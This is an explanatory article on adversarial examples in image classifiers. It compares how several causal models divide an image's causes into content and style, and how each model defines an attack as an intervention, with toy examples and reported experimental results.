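# Content and style in causal models of images: how they define adversarial vulnerability

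## Adversarial examples and structural causal models

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly, usually too slightly for people to notice, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Image classifiers are the standard case. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a robin that a network called VGG-19 labels correctly with 98.23% confidence. Changing each pixel by at most 4/255 of its full range makes the network put the bird in a different category, though the picture looks the same to a person. Researchers have puzzled over the effect since *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and still disagree about its cause.

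One group of explanations starts from the causes of an image. Its content (C) consists of the causes that also determine its label, such as the kind of animal in front of the camera. Its style (S) consists of the causes that affect the image but not the label, such as the lighting or the viewpoint. On this view, a classifier is vulnerable because it relies on style. Judging that claim requires some familiarity with the basic vocabulary of causal models and with the ordinary definition of an attack, which doesn't mention causes.

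### Attacks and adversarial training

Write X for the natural image, Y for its label and E for the perturbation, so that the network receives X + E. A loss function measures how wrong the network's output is for given parameters θ. The attacker also needs a rule for which perturbations count as small. The most common rule allows any E that moves no pixel value by more than a fixed ε, and the permitted perturbations then form a small ball B around the image. An attack is a search for the worst of them:

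maximise, over E in B, loss(θ, X + E, Y).

Projected gradient descent, the standard search method, repeatedly moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss. Whenever a step takes the image outside the ball, the method moves it back to the nearest point inside.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

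minimise, over θ, the average of [ the maximum, over E in B, of loss(θ, X + E, Y) ].

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is adversarial training, which in practice means attacking each batch of training images and then updating the network on the attacked images with their original labels. If the average loss is close to zero, almost no permitted perturbation can fool the network. This guarantee covers only perturbations in B, a stand-in for "looks the same to a person", and Mądry and colleagues leave better notions of perceptual similarity to future work.

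Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that adversarial training is still the dominant defence and that networks remain far less robust than human vision. They also explain the usual score, robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Researchers can't check every perturbation, so they run a set of strong attacks and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound, since a better attack might make the network misclassify more images. Their best network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried.

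### Features that predict well and break easily

The formula defines vulnerability but does not explain it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known explanation in terms of the data. In that paper, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number. With labels Y coded as +1 and −1, and f adjusted to average zero, a feature is useful if the average of Y·f(X) is clearly positive. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive even when an attacker chooses, for every image, the E in B that makes Y·f(X + E) smallest. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. Ordinary training rewards robust and non-robust features alike, so a network learns both.

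Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features exist in real data by choosing a wrong class for each training image, adding a small perturbation that made an ordinary network assign that class, and relabelling the image with it. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with a picture of a dog labelled "cat", for example. Yet a new network trained only on this set reached 63.3% accuracy on the normal CIFAR-10 test set when the wrong classes were random, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. A little of that accuracy may come from robust features, because the perturbation can tie them weakly to the new label. In a stricter version of the experiment, the original class determined the wrong one (every dog becomes a cat, say), so relying on robust features would lead the new network to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%.

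Standard datasets therefore contain brittle patterns that predict the label. The definitions sort features by their behaviour but don't explain how the making of a photograph produces a brittle pattern and ties it to the class. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that classifiers' use of these patterns is unsurprising, "given such features exist in real-world datasets". *Feature Averaging (2024)* presents a theoretical setting in which networks provably learn non-robust features although more robust ones are available, but that result concerns which features a network learns, and the setting assumes that the features exist.

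The finding also covers less than the paper's title suggests. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that vulnerability can have other sources. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for adversarial samples that don't use any feature of the data and look like blind spots of one particular set of weights. A causal account of where non-robust features come from doesn't cover those cases.

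### Causal tools on one small graph

A structural causal model has one assignment per variable, which sets the variable's value from its direct causes and independent noise. Its causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and must contain no loops. In *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) use this framework, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, to describe robustness as stability under interventions.

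Suppose a desk gets light from a window and a lamp. A meter on the desk measures the light, and there is a solar panel on the roof.

- Sun := 1 or 0, by the toss of a fair coin
- Lamp := 1 or 0, by the toss of a second fair coin
- Meter := Sun + Lamp
- Panel := Sun, except that one time in ten a fault flips the value

The graph is Lamp → Meter ← Sun → Panel. The sign := means that the sun affects the meter, but no change to the meter affects the sun.

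An intervention replaces one variable's assignment and leaves the others as they were. A hard intervention fixes the variable at a value. For example, if someone covers the meter's sensor so that it reads 0, written do(Meter = 0), the panel still shows 1 half the time, as before. Observing a reading of 0 is different, because an uncovered meter reads 0 only when the sun is not shining, and then the panel shows 1 only one time in ten.

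A soft intervention replaces a variable's rule with a new one. For example, a switch could replace the lamp's coin toss and turn the lamp on exactly when the sun is not shining, so that Lamp := 1 − Sun. The sun, the panel and the way the meter adds stay the same, but the meter now always reads 1 and carries no information about the panel. An attacker who computes a perturbation from the image does something similar.

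Counterfactuals concern a single occasion. If the lamp is off and the meter reads 1, we can ask what the meter would have read on that occasion with the lamp on. We first use the observations to infer the unseen circumstances, which here means that the sun must be shining. We then change the lamp's assignment to Lamp := 1 and recompute, which gives 2 with certainty, whereas do(Lamp = 1) over all occasions gives 1 or 2 with equal chance. Counterfactuals are hard to establish because they depend on the assignments themselves as well as the arrows, and no experiment can replay the same occasion with the lamp on.

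The graph also shows where dependence can come from. Meter and Panel are dependent, although neither affects the other, because the sun affects both. This dependence from a common cause is called confounding, and it disappears once the state of the sun is known. The meter is a collider, a variable with two causes. Sun and Lamp are independent coin tosses, but when the meter reads 1, exactly one of them is on, so knowing the meter's value makes them dependent. It also makes Lamp and Panel dependent, although the lamp doesn't affect the panel. When the meter reads 1, the panel shows 1 one time in ten if the lamp is on and nine times in ten if it is off.

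The general rule concerns paths, which are chains of arrows pointing in either direction. Conditioning on a variable in the middle of a path blocks the path, unless that variable is a collider. A collider blocks the path unless we condition on it or on one of its effects. If every path between two variables is blocked, they are independent given the variables we condition on, whatever the assignments are.

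An open path permits dependence but does not guarantee it, and deterministic assignments are a common reason that dependence is absent. If the lamp had a bulb twice as strong, so that Meter := Sun + 2·Lamp, each of the readings 0, 1, 2 and 3 would correspond to one combination of sun and lamp. The reading would then determine the state of the sun, and the lamp would add no information about the panel. Lamp and Panel would be independent given the reading, even though the arrows are unchanged and conditioning on the meter still opens the path between them. Even with the weaker bulb, they are dependent only at a reading of 1, because 0 and 2 also determine both causes. Faithfulness is the assumption that open paths do carry dependence. For images, the question is whether a picture determines its content exactly, as the strong bulb's readings determine the state of the sun.

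### From domain adaptation to adversarial examples

The split between stable and changeable causes of an image comes from domain adaptation, the problem of training a classifier on data from one source, or domain, and using it on data from another. It was later applied to adversarial examples. Mingming Gong and colleagues proposed a model of this kind in 2016 that required the domain of each image to be known. *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* (Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, 2017) uses the same structure without this requirement. It calls the stable part "core" features, whose distribution within a class is the same across domains. In its model, outside interventions can change the "style" features, such as position, brightness or image quality, but not the core features.

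In one experiment, they lowered the quality of the training photographs of people wearing glasses and trained a small network to detect glasses. Its error was 2% on new photographs of the same kind and 65% when they reversed the link between glasses and poor quality. They treated adversarial examples as a related problem, which they associated with robustness to every distribution within a small distance of the training data. They wanted robustness to the distributions that changes in style can produce, which may be far from the training data.

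Work applying causal models to attacks followed from 2020. That year, Cheng Zhang and colleagues described an attack as an intervention on the natural data distribution. *CausalAdv* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) cites their paper for this idea, so its claim to be the first attempt to use causality to understand adversarial vulnerability is too strong. *CausalAdv* adds an explicit graph of content, style, label and perturbation, and proposes that the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues come from the association between style and label. Gong also worked on the 2016 domain-adaptation model.

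The idea has had little influence on the wider field. In *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) call the cause of adversarial examples an open question and list four main hypotheses: the near-linear behaviour of networks, blind spots and overfitting, steep gradients near decision boundaries, and sensitivity to high-frequency signals. In *A decade of adversarial examples*, Trusov, Limonova and Arlazarov (2025) review similar hypotheses and favour a mismatch between the built-in assumptions of networks and those of human vision. Salvatore and colleagues also find no consensus. They review six families of theory, including non-robust features, and then propose a geometric theory of their own. None of the three reviews lists a causal explanation or argues against one.

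*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that key assumptions behind the existing high-dimensional explanations of adversarial vulnerability fail in experiments. It leaves open how geometry, real data distributions and network architecture combine to produce that vulnerability. A causal model of images is a hypothesis about one of these factors, the data distributions.

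## Content and style as causes of an image

A causal model of images represents an image X with the assignment X := g(C, S), where content C and style S are two groups of latent variables that no dataset records. The generator g represents the whole process that turns a scene into a picture. Content and style both affect the pixels, but only content determines the label.

This definition doesn't determine whether a particular cause, such as the colour of a horse, is content or style. Researchers have used four tests: whether the cause matters for the task, whether it causes the label, whether it stays the same when engineers alter training images, and whether an outsider could change it. The same cause can be content under one test and style under another.

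### Sorting by the label

*CausalAdv* uses relevance to the task. It puts the content-related causes of an image into C and all the others, which it also calls nuisance factors, into S. It then assumes that only C is relevant to the label. Its examples of style are texture, geometric transformations and shifts between data sources. If each U is independent noise and θ is the network's parameters, the model looks like this:

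- C := U_C
- S := U_S
- X := g(C, S)
- Y := h(C, U_Y)
- E := a(X, Y, θ, U_E)

The perturbation E has its own node. The paper writes out only the last assignment, and the other four restate the arrows in its graph, C → X ← S and C → Y. The independence of C and S is a separate assumption, because putting "everything else" into S does not guarantee it. For example, cows tend to stand on grass, so the content (cow) is correlated with the style (grass).

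C and S are unobserved, so the training method in *CausalAdv* estimates them. It uses the class scores from the network's last linear layer as the content. For style, it uses a noisy reading of the directions in the network's internal representation that are uncorrelated with those scores. The estimate therefore depends on what the network already uses, although the definition is about the scene. If the network has learned to recognise cows by the grass, for example, the estimated content includes the grass.

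Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CausalDiff*, draw the same arrows but define content as whatever causes the label. For a picture of a horse, C covers the characteristics of the eyes, ears, nose and mouth, while S covers the coat colour and the background. They built a toy dataset of 2,000 points in which every assignment is known. They drew C and S from two normal distributions, used random weights to turn C into a score, and labelled each point by which side of the middle score it fell on. They then applied a random matrix to C and S jointly to get X.

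For photographs, *CausalDiff* uses a diffusion model as its generator, which makes an image by removing noise step by step, guided by C and S. The training loss rewards reconstructing X from C and S and predicting Y from C alone, and it penalises information that C and S share. This penalty pushes the estimates of C and S towards independence, whereas *CausalAdv* assumes that content and style are independent.

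The drawback of using the label to separate content from style is that a background that usually appears with a class also helps to predict Y, so minimizing the loss can lead the model to encode the background in C. *CausalDiff* cites theoretical work by Liu and colleagues for the claim that models of this kind are identifiable under mild conditions, meaning that the data determine the latent variables.

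### Sorting by what can change

The other two tests can do without the label. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, start from data augmentation, the practice of making altered copies of a training image by cropping, recolouring or flipping it. Self-supervised learning uses such copies in place of labels and trains a network to give similar outputs for two copies of one image. Content is the part of the latent variables that every copy shares, and style is the part that may change:

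- C := f_C(U_C)
- S := f_S(C, U_S)
- X := g(C, S)
- X′ := g(C, S′), where X′ is the altered copy and S′ its new style

In the model of von Kügelgen and colleagues, content may influence style, and there is no label. Object class counts as content only if the augmentations leave it unchanged, so the choice of augmentation "implicitly determines the content-style partition". They describe an earlier method of this family, ReLIC (Mitrovic and colleagues, 2020), as treating an augmentation as a hard intervention on style and assuming that content and style are independent.

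A theorem shows how to find the content under this definition. It assumes that g is invertible, that every combination of C and S can occur, and that each style variable has some chance of changing between copies. A network is trained to give both copies the same output while spreading its outputs for different images as widely as possible. Any output that depended on S would differ between the copies, and the spreading rules out a constant output. In the limit of unlimited data and perfect training, the output is a one-to-one function of C.

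Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen ask instead what an outsider could intervene on. Their core features play the part of C, and in their model the label comes first:

- Y := k_Y(D, U_Y)
- ID := k_ID(Y, U_ID)
- C := k_C(Y, ID)
- S := k_S(Y, ID, U_S) + Δ
- X := g(C, S)

D is a hidden domain, such as the place where the photographs were taken, and ID is the identity of the person or object. S is style because the outside intervention Δ, whose distribution may depend on D, enters only the assignment for S. In one example, a classifier has to tell adults from children in drawings of stick figures. Height is content because it is hard to intervene on, and the way the figure moves is style.

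Content C depends on the identity ID as well as the label Y, so it can include features of a person that are unrelated to the label. If the task is to detect glasses, the shape of someone's face is content under this definition, but it would be style if content were defined by relevance to the label.

Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020), in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, also sort the causes of an image by whether someone can intervene on them, but their model has no separate content variable. The label Y itself causes the image, along with two latent variables, M and Z. M contains the causes that someone can manipulate artificially, and Z contains those that nobody can manipulate "in the application context". For handwritten digits, Z is the writing style, and M covers shifts, rotations and noise. They call the model deep CAMA and write it as a product of probabilities, p(Y) ·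 p(Z) · p(M) · p(X | Y, Z, M).

They also draw two variants of the graph, one with an arrow Y → M and one in which Y and M have a common cause. The product leaves out both links because an intervention on M cuts every arrow into it. During training, M is 0 for every unaltered image. Zhang, Zhang and Li also trained the model on shifted digits, then used it to redraw such digits with M reset to 0. The model drew the same digit but moved it back to the centre, so M had come to represent position.

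The four tests can classify the same feature differently. The slant of a person's handwriting does not affect which digit they wrote, so it is style for *CausalAdv* and *CausalDiff*. For von Kügelgen and colleagues, it is content if the augmentations only shift the picture, because both copies then have the same slant. In deep CAMA, it belongs to Z, which is irrelevant to the label and which an attacker cannot change.

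| Model | Dividing line | Arrows | Observed | Demand on the generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CausalAdv* | Relevance to the task | C → X ← S, C → Y; X, Y and θ → E | Images and labels | None stated |
| *CausalDiff* | Causing the label | C → X ← S, C → Y | Images and labels | A probability distribution over images |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Staying fixed under augmentation | C → X ← S, C → S | Pairs of altered copies, no labels | Smooth and invertible |
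| Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen | Being closed to outside intervention | Y → ID; Y and ID → C and S; C → X ← S; D → Y; D → Δ → S | Images, labels, and identity for some images | Differentiable; linear in S for one theorem |
| Zhang, Zhang and Li | Being closed to outside intervention, with Y in place of C | Y → X, Z → X, M → X | Images, labels, and whether an image is unaltered | A probability distribution over images |

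### Whether an image determines its content

The last column matters because the models differ in whether an image determines its content. Content is recoverable if two different contents can never produce the same image, so that C is a function of X. Otherwise images are lossy, and even a perfect observer can only assign a probability to each possible content. The light meter on the desk was lossy with the weaker bulb but not with the stronger one.

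A process can lose information without being random, as the meter did. When a camera adds random grain to every picture, the content can still be recovered as long as the grain never makes a horse look like a cow.

Only von Kügelgen and colleagues assume outright that content is recoverable. Their g is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse. This is a stronger assumption than recoverability requires, because the image then determines its style as well. They tested the theory on rendered pictures of seven kinds of object, such as a teapot, a hare and a dragon, in which 11 variables fix the whole image. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, so the possible pictures form a very thin surface in the space of all pixel combinations. They acknowledge that some of their technical assumptions may not hold exactly in practice. For example, the theory treats every latent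 variable as continuous, but the kind of object is discrete.

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's generator has no noise of its own but need not be invertible. One of their theorems, about large changes in style, requires X := k(C) + W·S, where W is a matrix of full rank, so different styles always give different images of the same content. But this does not guarantee that C can be recovered from the image, because two contents can still give the same image if a change of style could alter the pixels in the same way as the change of content.

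In deep CAMA and *CausalDiff*, g is a probability distribution over images, so an image may, but need not, lose information about its causes. The two models handle this possible ambiguity differently. To classify an image, deep CAMA (Zhang, Zhang and Li) samples several values of Z for each class, estimates how probable the image is under that class, and uses Bayes' rule to compute a probability for every label. *CausalDiff* searches for the single pair of C and S that makes the image most probable and predicts the label from that C. Its classifier therefore treats content as recoverable from the image, although the generator doesn't guarantee that it is.

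*CausalAdv* states no condition on g, but its explanation of vulnerability requires that images not fully determine their content. If an image did fully determine its content, style could add no information about the label.

### Colour, background and rotation

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen say in a footnote that whether grey is part of what makes an elephant depends on the circumstances. In an experiment on this question, they trained a small network to tell horses from elephants using 1,850 images, which included greyscale copies of 250 elephant photographs. The network misclassified 24% of ordinary test photographs, but 52% when the test horses were grey and the elephants reddish brown.

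With an added penalty for giving different predictions for a photograph and its grey copy, the network's error was about 30% on both test sets. Pairing the images this way treats colour as style. It made the network stable but caused more errors on ordinary photographs, where colour is a real clue.

*CausalDiff* counts a horse's coat as style, which is right if the labels are species. If the labels were coat colors such as "bay" and "chestnut", the same coat in the same photograph would be content. Under the label-based tests, whether a cause is content or style therefore depends on the labels.

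Under the augmentation test, whether a property counts as content or style depends on the alterations used. Von Kügelgen and colleagues trained networks on their rendered objects with different augmentations, then tried to predict each latent variable from the network's output and measured the share of its variation that the predictions explained. For the object's hue, that share was 0.10 with recoloured copies, which made hue style, and 0.87 with large crops, which made it content.

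In the same experiment, training did not always recover everything the definition counts as content. The kind of object in an image, such as a teapot or a dragon, stays the same after recolouring or cropping, so it should be content in both cases. Yet the networks' outputs predicted it poorly, with scores of 0.42 for recolouring and 0.28 for large crops. The score rose to 0.97 when the copies differed in both ways. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on a single alteration had instead learned other shared properties that were easier to encode.

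*CausalDiff* and deep CAMA both treat background as style, and it seems the clearest case of it. In the rendered pictures, though, crops left the background's hue intact, and the hue could be predicted almost perfectly from the networks' outputs, so it was content by the augmentation test. Backgrounds that correlate with a class are also hard to fit into *CausalAdv*, whose S must be independent of C. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen can accommodate them, because their S depends on Y. In one of their examples, outdoor photographs are brighter and more often show people in sunglasses, but brightness is still style, no matter how well it predicts glasses.

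Some datasets don't show which causes of an image are style. *Implicit Non-Causal Factors are Out via Dataset Splitting* (2026), a paper on detecting objects in photographs, considers road scenes in which the road is snowy in one dataset and dry in another. Comparing the two datasets shows that the road surface is style. But if every car in a dataset is white, a model may learn whiteness as part of what a car is. Nothing in such data separates whiteness from the shape of a car, so that knowledge has to come from outside the data.

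Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen treat the rotation of handwritten digits as style, and Zhang, Zhang and Li treat it as a manipulable cause. Both treatments are reasonable for small angles, but if S can be any angle, a 6 turned by 180 degrees looks nearly the same as an upright 9, and the content can no longer be recovered from the image. The problem disappears if S stays within 30 degrees of upright. Whether content is recoverable therefore depends on both the generator and the range of styles it receives.

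### Pixel noise

Pixel noise is the case most relevant to adversarial examples, and its treatment in the models is inconsistent. Zhang, Zhang and Li list noise under M, with shifts and rotations, and describe attacks on images as interventions on M. Later in the paper, they warn that the standard gradient-based attacks may not be valid by their definition, because the perturbation depends on the label. They conclude that their design excludes such attacks.

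Zhao, Pisu and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification*, extend deep CAMA and let M stand for the adversarial perturbation. By their account, the attacker computes M from the label Y, the input and the network's parameters, and M, Y and Z then cause the input. Because they use the same symbols for the input before and after the attack, the graph, taken literally, contains a loop, which a causal graph must not have. Their probability model also treats M as independent of Y, even though the attacker uses Y to compute M.

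*Implicit Non-Causal Factors are Out via Dataset Splitting* argues for counting perturbations as non-causal factors, its term for style. The paper points out that neither has a causal link to the label, and that people don't notice perturbations and usually don't notice any difficulty from non-causal factors.

A change that is hard to see can still count as style. In their experiment on glasses and image quality, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen changed the quality by compressing the files more strongly, and they describe the change as barely visible to the human eye. They drew the compression level at random, without reference to any network, so it fits their definition of style.

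Whether noise can be a cause of an image depends on when it enters. Grain from a camera sensor arises while the picture forms, so it can be part of the style S or of the generator's own randomness. An attacker's perturbation depends on the finished picture, so it can't be one of that picture's causes. *CausalAdv* follows this order by treating the image X, the perturbation E and the attacked image X + E as separate variables. In *CausalDiff*, the attacker also adds the perturbation to a finished image, but the defence, after a first cleaning step, tries to move what remains of it into S.

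Whether content C and style S alone can account for a perturbed image depends on the assumptions made about the generator g. If g is invertible, natural images lie on a thin surface, and almost any small change to the pixels moves an image off it. No pair of C and S produces the perturbed image, so the perturbation needs its own node in the graph. If the generator is probabilistic, the perturbed image can still have some probability under every pair, and a search for the most probable C and S returns an answer. Whether the inferred content is correct depends on how the generator distributes probability around natural images, which the arrows of the graph do not determine.

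## An attack as an intervention, and the adversarial distribution it produces

Describing attacks with a causal model requires choosing which of its variables an attacker may change. According to *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), this choice is part of specifying the model, because the model's assignments must hold under every intervention it permits. The paper treats attacks as violations of the usual statistical assumption that training and test images come from the same distribution. The distribution of attacked images depends on which variables the attacker may change, and causal models of images differ in which ones they allow.

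### A rule for the perturbation

Zhang, Gong and colleagues permit interventions on one variable only. In *CausalAdv*, that variable is the perturbation E, with the assignment

E := a(X, Y, θ, U_E).

X is the image the attacker modifies, Y is the answer the attacker tries to steer the network away from, and θ is the network's parameters. U_E covers whatever else varies, such as the random starting point of projected gradient descent. The network receives X + E.

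Natural and attacked images both come from this one model. The hard intervention do(E = 0) adds nothing to any image, so the network receives X, and the joint distribution of input and label is the natural distribution P(X, Y). To describe an attack, Zhang, Gong and colleagues replace the rule a with a new one:

E := the perturbation in B that maximises loss(θ, X + E, Y).

The attack is a soft intervention because E still depends on the image, the label and the network, much as the desk lamp on its switch depended on the sun. Applying the new rule to every image gives a joint distribution of X + E and Y, which they define as the adversarial distribution and write P_θ(X + E, Y).

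A toy example with two-pixel images shows why the subscript matters. Half the images have the label +1 and half −1. Pixel 1 equals the label in 80% of images and has the opposite sign in the rest. Pixel 2 is always 0, like a corner that is black in every photograph. Network A adds pixel 1 to four times pixel 2 and outputs the sign of the total. Network B subtracts four times pixel 2 instead. On natural images, the two networks give identical outputs and are right 80% of the time, the best any network can do.

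If the attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.5, the loss-maximising attack on network A lowers both pixels by 0.5 when the label is +1 and raises both by 0.5 when it is −1. Network A then misclassifies every image, but network B classifies the same images correctly because pixel 2 has the opposite effect on its output. An attack on B produces the reverse result. The adversarial distribution therefore depends on the network as well as the dataset, and can differ between networks that agree on all natural images.

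Networks trained on the same photographs have more in common than A and B. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained copies of the Inception v3 network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Two copies differed only in their random initial weights and the order of the training images. The researchers tested perturbed images that fooled one copy on the other. Of the images perturbed in a single step, 56% also fooled the second copy, compared with 13% of those perturbed in many small steps towards the class to which the first copy gave the lowest probability.

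Training complicates the definition further because it changes θ. Zhang, Gong and colleagues point out that fitting the classifier to the adversarial distribution also changes that distribution. Adversarial training accounts for this by recomputing the perturbations from the current network at every step.

The definition also assumes that the attacker finds the maximum, which no practical search guarantees, so in practice the distribution depends on the search method as well as on θ. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on perturbations that take one step towards the least likely class. With pixel changes of up to 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, the network classified 73.9% of such images correctly, but accuracy fell to 1.5% when the attack took twenty small steps towards the same class. The quality of an alignment with the adversarial distribution therefore depends on how well the attack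 approximates the maximum.

### Attackers who know less

Zhang, Gong and colleagues explain other kinds of attack by deleting causes of E. Deleting θ gives black-box attacks, in which the attacker doesn't know the network's parameters. Deleting X gives universal attacks, which use one perturbation for many images. Deleting both Y and θ leaves a fixed transformation of the image, which can test how sensitive a network is to small changes.

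The scheme is a little too simple for two of these cases. Black-box attackers often compute perturbations on a substitute network and rely on the overlap that Kurakin and colleagues measured. Their perturbations have an arrow from the substitute's parameters but none from θ. Other black-box attackers send images to the target and observe its outputs. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, count access to such input-output pairs as a black-box setting. The outputs depend on θ, so the arrow from θ to E remains even though these attackers never see the parameters.

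A universal attack uses one pattern for all images, so both X and Y must be removed as causes of E. If only X is removed, the attack could still use a different pattern for each class. With a single pattern, the attacker can no longer maximise the loss on each image and instead picks the pattern that does the most damage on average over the distribution of images.

### Interventions on the causes of an image

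In *CausalAdv*, the attacker perturbs an existing image, whereas in deep CAMA, the model of Zhang, Zhang and Li, the attacker changes some of the image's causes. A valid perturbation in deep CAMA is an intervention do(M = m) on the manipulable causes M. The generator then produces the manipulated image from m and the original values of the label Y and the non-manipulable causes Z. Zhang, Zhang and Li rule out interventions on Y, or on anything that causes Y, because these would change the true label.

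For example, someone may change the lighting in a photograph of an elephant, and the elephant is still there. Zhang, Zhang and Li contrast this kind of intervention, on a single image, with domain adaptation, which considers interventions on a whole dataset. Their definition does not refer to the network or limit the size of m.

They doubt the standard gradient-based attacks because a change computed from the true label risks altering the true class. The graph doesn't quite support this, since a rule that takes Y as an input does not change Y. The danger is that the altered image may look like another class, and a manipulation that ignores the label, such as turning every digit upside down, can be just as harmful.

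Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen let the outsider act on style by adding the shift Δ to it. They limit the shift with a budget, ξ, which they measure against the natural variation of style. For all images with the same label and the same person or object, let Σ be the covariance matrix of the style variables. Moving the style of one image by δ costs

δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ,

which for a single style variable is the squared size of the shift in standard deviations. The distance between an old and a new distribution of style is the lowest average cost of turning one into the other, calculated within each group and then averaged over the groups. The permitted distributions are those within a distance ξ of the training distribution.

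Suppose that the brightness of one person's photographs varies with a standard deviation of 10 units and their tilt varies independently with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. Brightening every photograph by 10 units then uses a budget of 1, as does tilting every photograph by 2 degrees. The budget limits the average over all photographs rather than the change to each one, so a budget of 1 also allows a shift of two standard deviations in a quarter of the photographs if the rest stay unchanged.

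Dividing by the natural variance makes the measured size of a shift grow without bound as the variance shrinks, so a change that never occurs naturally is ruled out. In the two-pixel example, this rule would allow no change to pixel 2 if it were a style variable, since it is always 0. The ball B allows a change of 0.5 in pixel 2, just as in pixel 1, and the change in pixel 2 distinguishes network A from network B. A classifier can therefore be safe against every shift within Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's limit and still be open to attack in *CausalAdv*.

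### Changes that carry through to their effects

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Where and How to Attack?*, object that most attacks change some features without updating the others that depend on them. For example, if a loan applicant's income rises and their debt stays the same, their debt-to-income ratio falls, so a fake application that raises the income but keeps the old ratio could not describe a real applicant. They require an attacker to change a variable and then update everything it affects according to the causal process.

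They explain the idea with a linear model of four unnamed variables. Here it is with names, and with every coefficient and noise variance set to 1:

- Exposure := U₁
- Illness := Exposure + U₂
- Room := U₃
- Reading := Illness + Room + U₄

A thermometer reading depends on how ill the patient is and how warm the room is. The task is to predict the illness from exposure, the reading and the room temperature, and the best prediction is ½·Exposure + ½·Reading − ½·Room.

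If someone tampers with the thermometer so that it reads 2 units too high, the prediction rises by 1, although the patient is no worse. If someone heats the room by 2 units, the reading also rises by 2, so the two terms cancel and the prediction stays the same. An attacker who records a room temperature 2 units too high and leaves the reading alone lowers the prediction by 1, but the record no longer matches any room. Changing the exposure changes the illness, so it doesn't count as an attack.

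Cai and colleagues prove a general version. To predict a label, a network needs only the label's Markov blanket, which consists of its causes, its effects, and the other causes of those effects. Intervening on an effect of the label changes the probability of the label given the other variables, so a network that has learned the old probabilities will make errors. These probabilities don't change if the intervention is on another cause of an effect.

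Changing the lighting or background of a picture fools networks, even though these are "other causes" of the picture. This is consistent with the result because the network does not receive these variables as inputs. If the room temperature is missing from the patient's record, the best prediction becomes ⅔·Exposure + ⅓·Reading, and heating the room by 2 units now raises the prediction by ⅔. Similarly, a network that receives only pixels must infer the lighting from them, and its estimate depends on the lighting that was common in training. For images, Cai and colleagues prove that if an intervention changes the probability of the label given the image, it must have changed the joint distribution of the latent variables. They argue, without proving it, that the converse holds in most cases.

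To attack an image, an attacker uses an encoder to estimate its latent variables, changes some of them, recomputes the effects of the change, and turns the result back into a picture. This is the counterfactual procedure from the lamp and meter example. An attacker with access to the network uses its gradients to choose the new values. An attacker without any network can choose them at random.

One test of this used computer-generated pictures of a pendulum and its shadow, which a network had to classify by the range the pendulum's angle fell into. The pendulum and a lamp together determine the shadow's length and position. Random changes, chosen without using any network, fooled a standard network, ResNet-50, on 84.2% of pictures when they altered the shadow's length and on 72.2% when they altered its position. Changing the lamp's angle, with the shadow moving accordingly, fooled it on 57.7%.

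The last figure is high for an intervention that should be nearly harmless. Cai and colleagues suggest that the networks had overfitted to the perfect simulated images and did worse on the imperfect generated ones. If so, this also explains part of the shadow attacks' success. The numbers also don't allow a fair comparison with pixel attacks, because adversarial training prepares a network for small pixel changes and not for moved shadows. Images from projected gradient descent fooled the ResNet-50 they targeted every time and an adversarially trained copy 0.3% of the time, while the best causal attack fooled them 99.4% and 98.6% of the time.

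For tables of measurements, where the network does receive the other causes as input, the evidence is mixed. Cai and colleagues found that intervening on such a cause had no effect on networks trained on their synthetic data. In a similar test on synthetic measurements, Zhang, Zhang and Li shifted the other causes by increasing amounts and let the effects follow, and found that an ordinary network's accuracy dropped sharply. A likely reason is that the network had learned the probabilities only for values like those in its training data, even though the probabilities stay the same at every value.

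This definition is hard to use mainly because it requires knowing the causal process, and Cai and colleagues call obtaining it an open challenge. On photographs of faces, their attack fooled the targeted ResNet-50 on 75.8% of images, while projected gradient descent fooled it on 100%. They attributed the gap to an incomplete causal graph.

### What the four definitions disagree about

| Definition | Does the attack depend on the network? | Chosen for | Limit | Why the label stays |
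|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CausalAdv* | Yes, through θ | Each image | E must lie in B | Y is not an effect of E |
| Zhang, Zhang and Li | No | Each image | Only M can change; no limit on size | The attacker leaves Y and its causes alone |
| Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen | The permitted set does not; its worst member does | A distribution | An average budget, relative to natural variance | The shift enters only S |
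| Cai and colleagues | Optional | Each image | Effects must follow the causal process | The attacker leaves Y and its causes alone |

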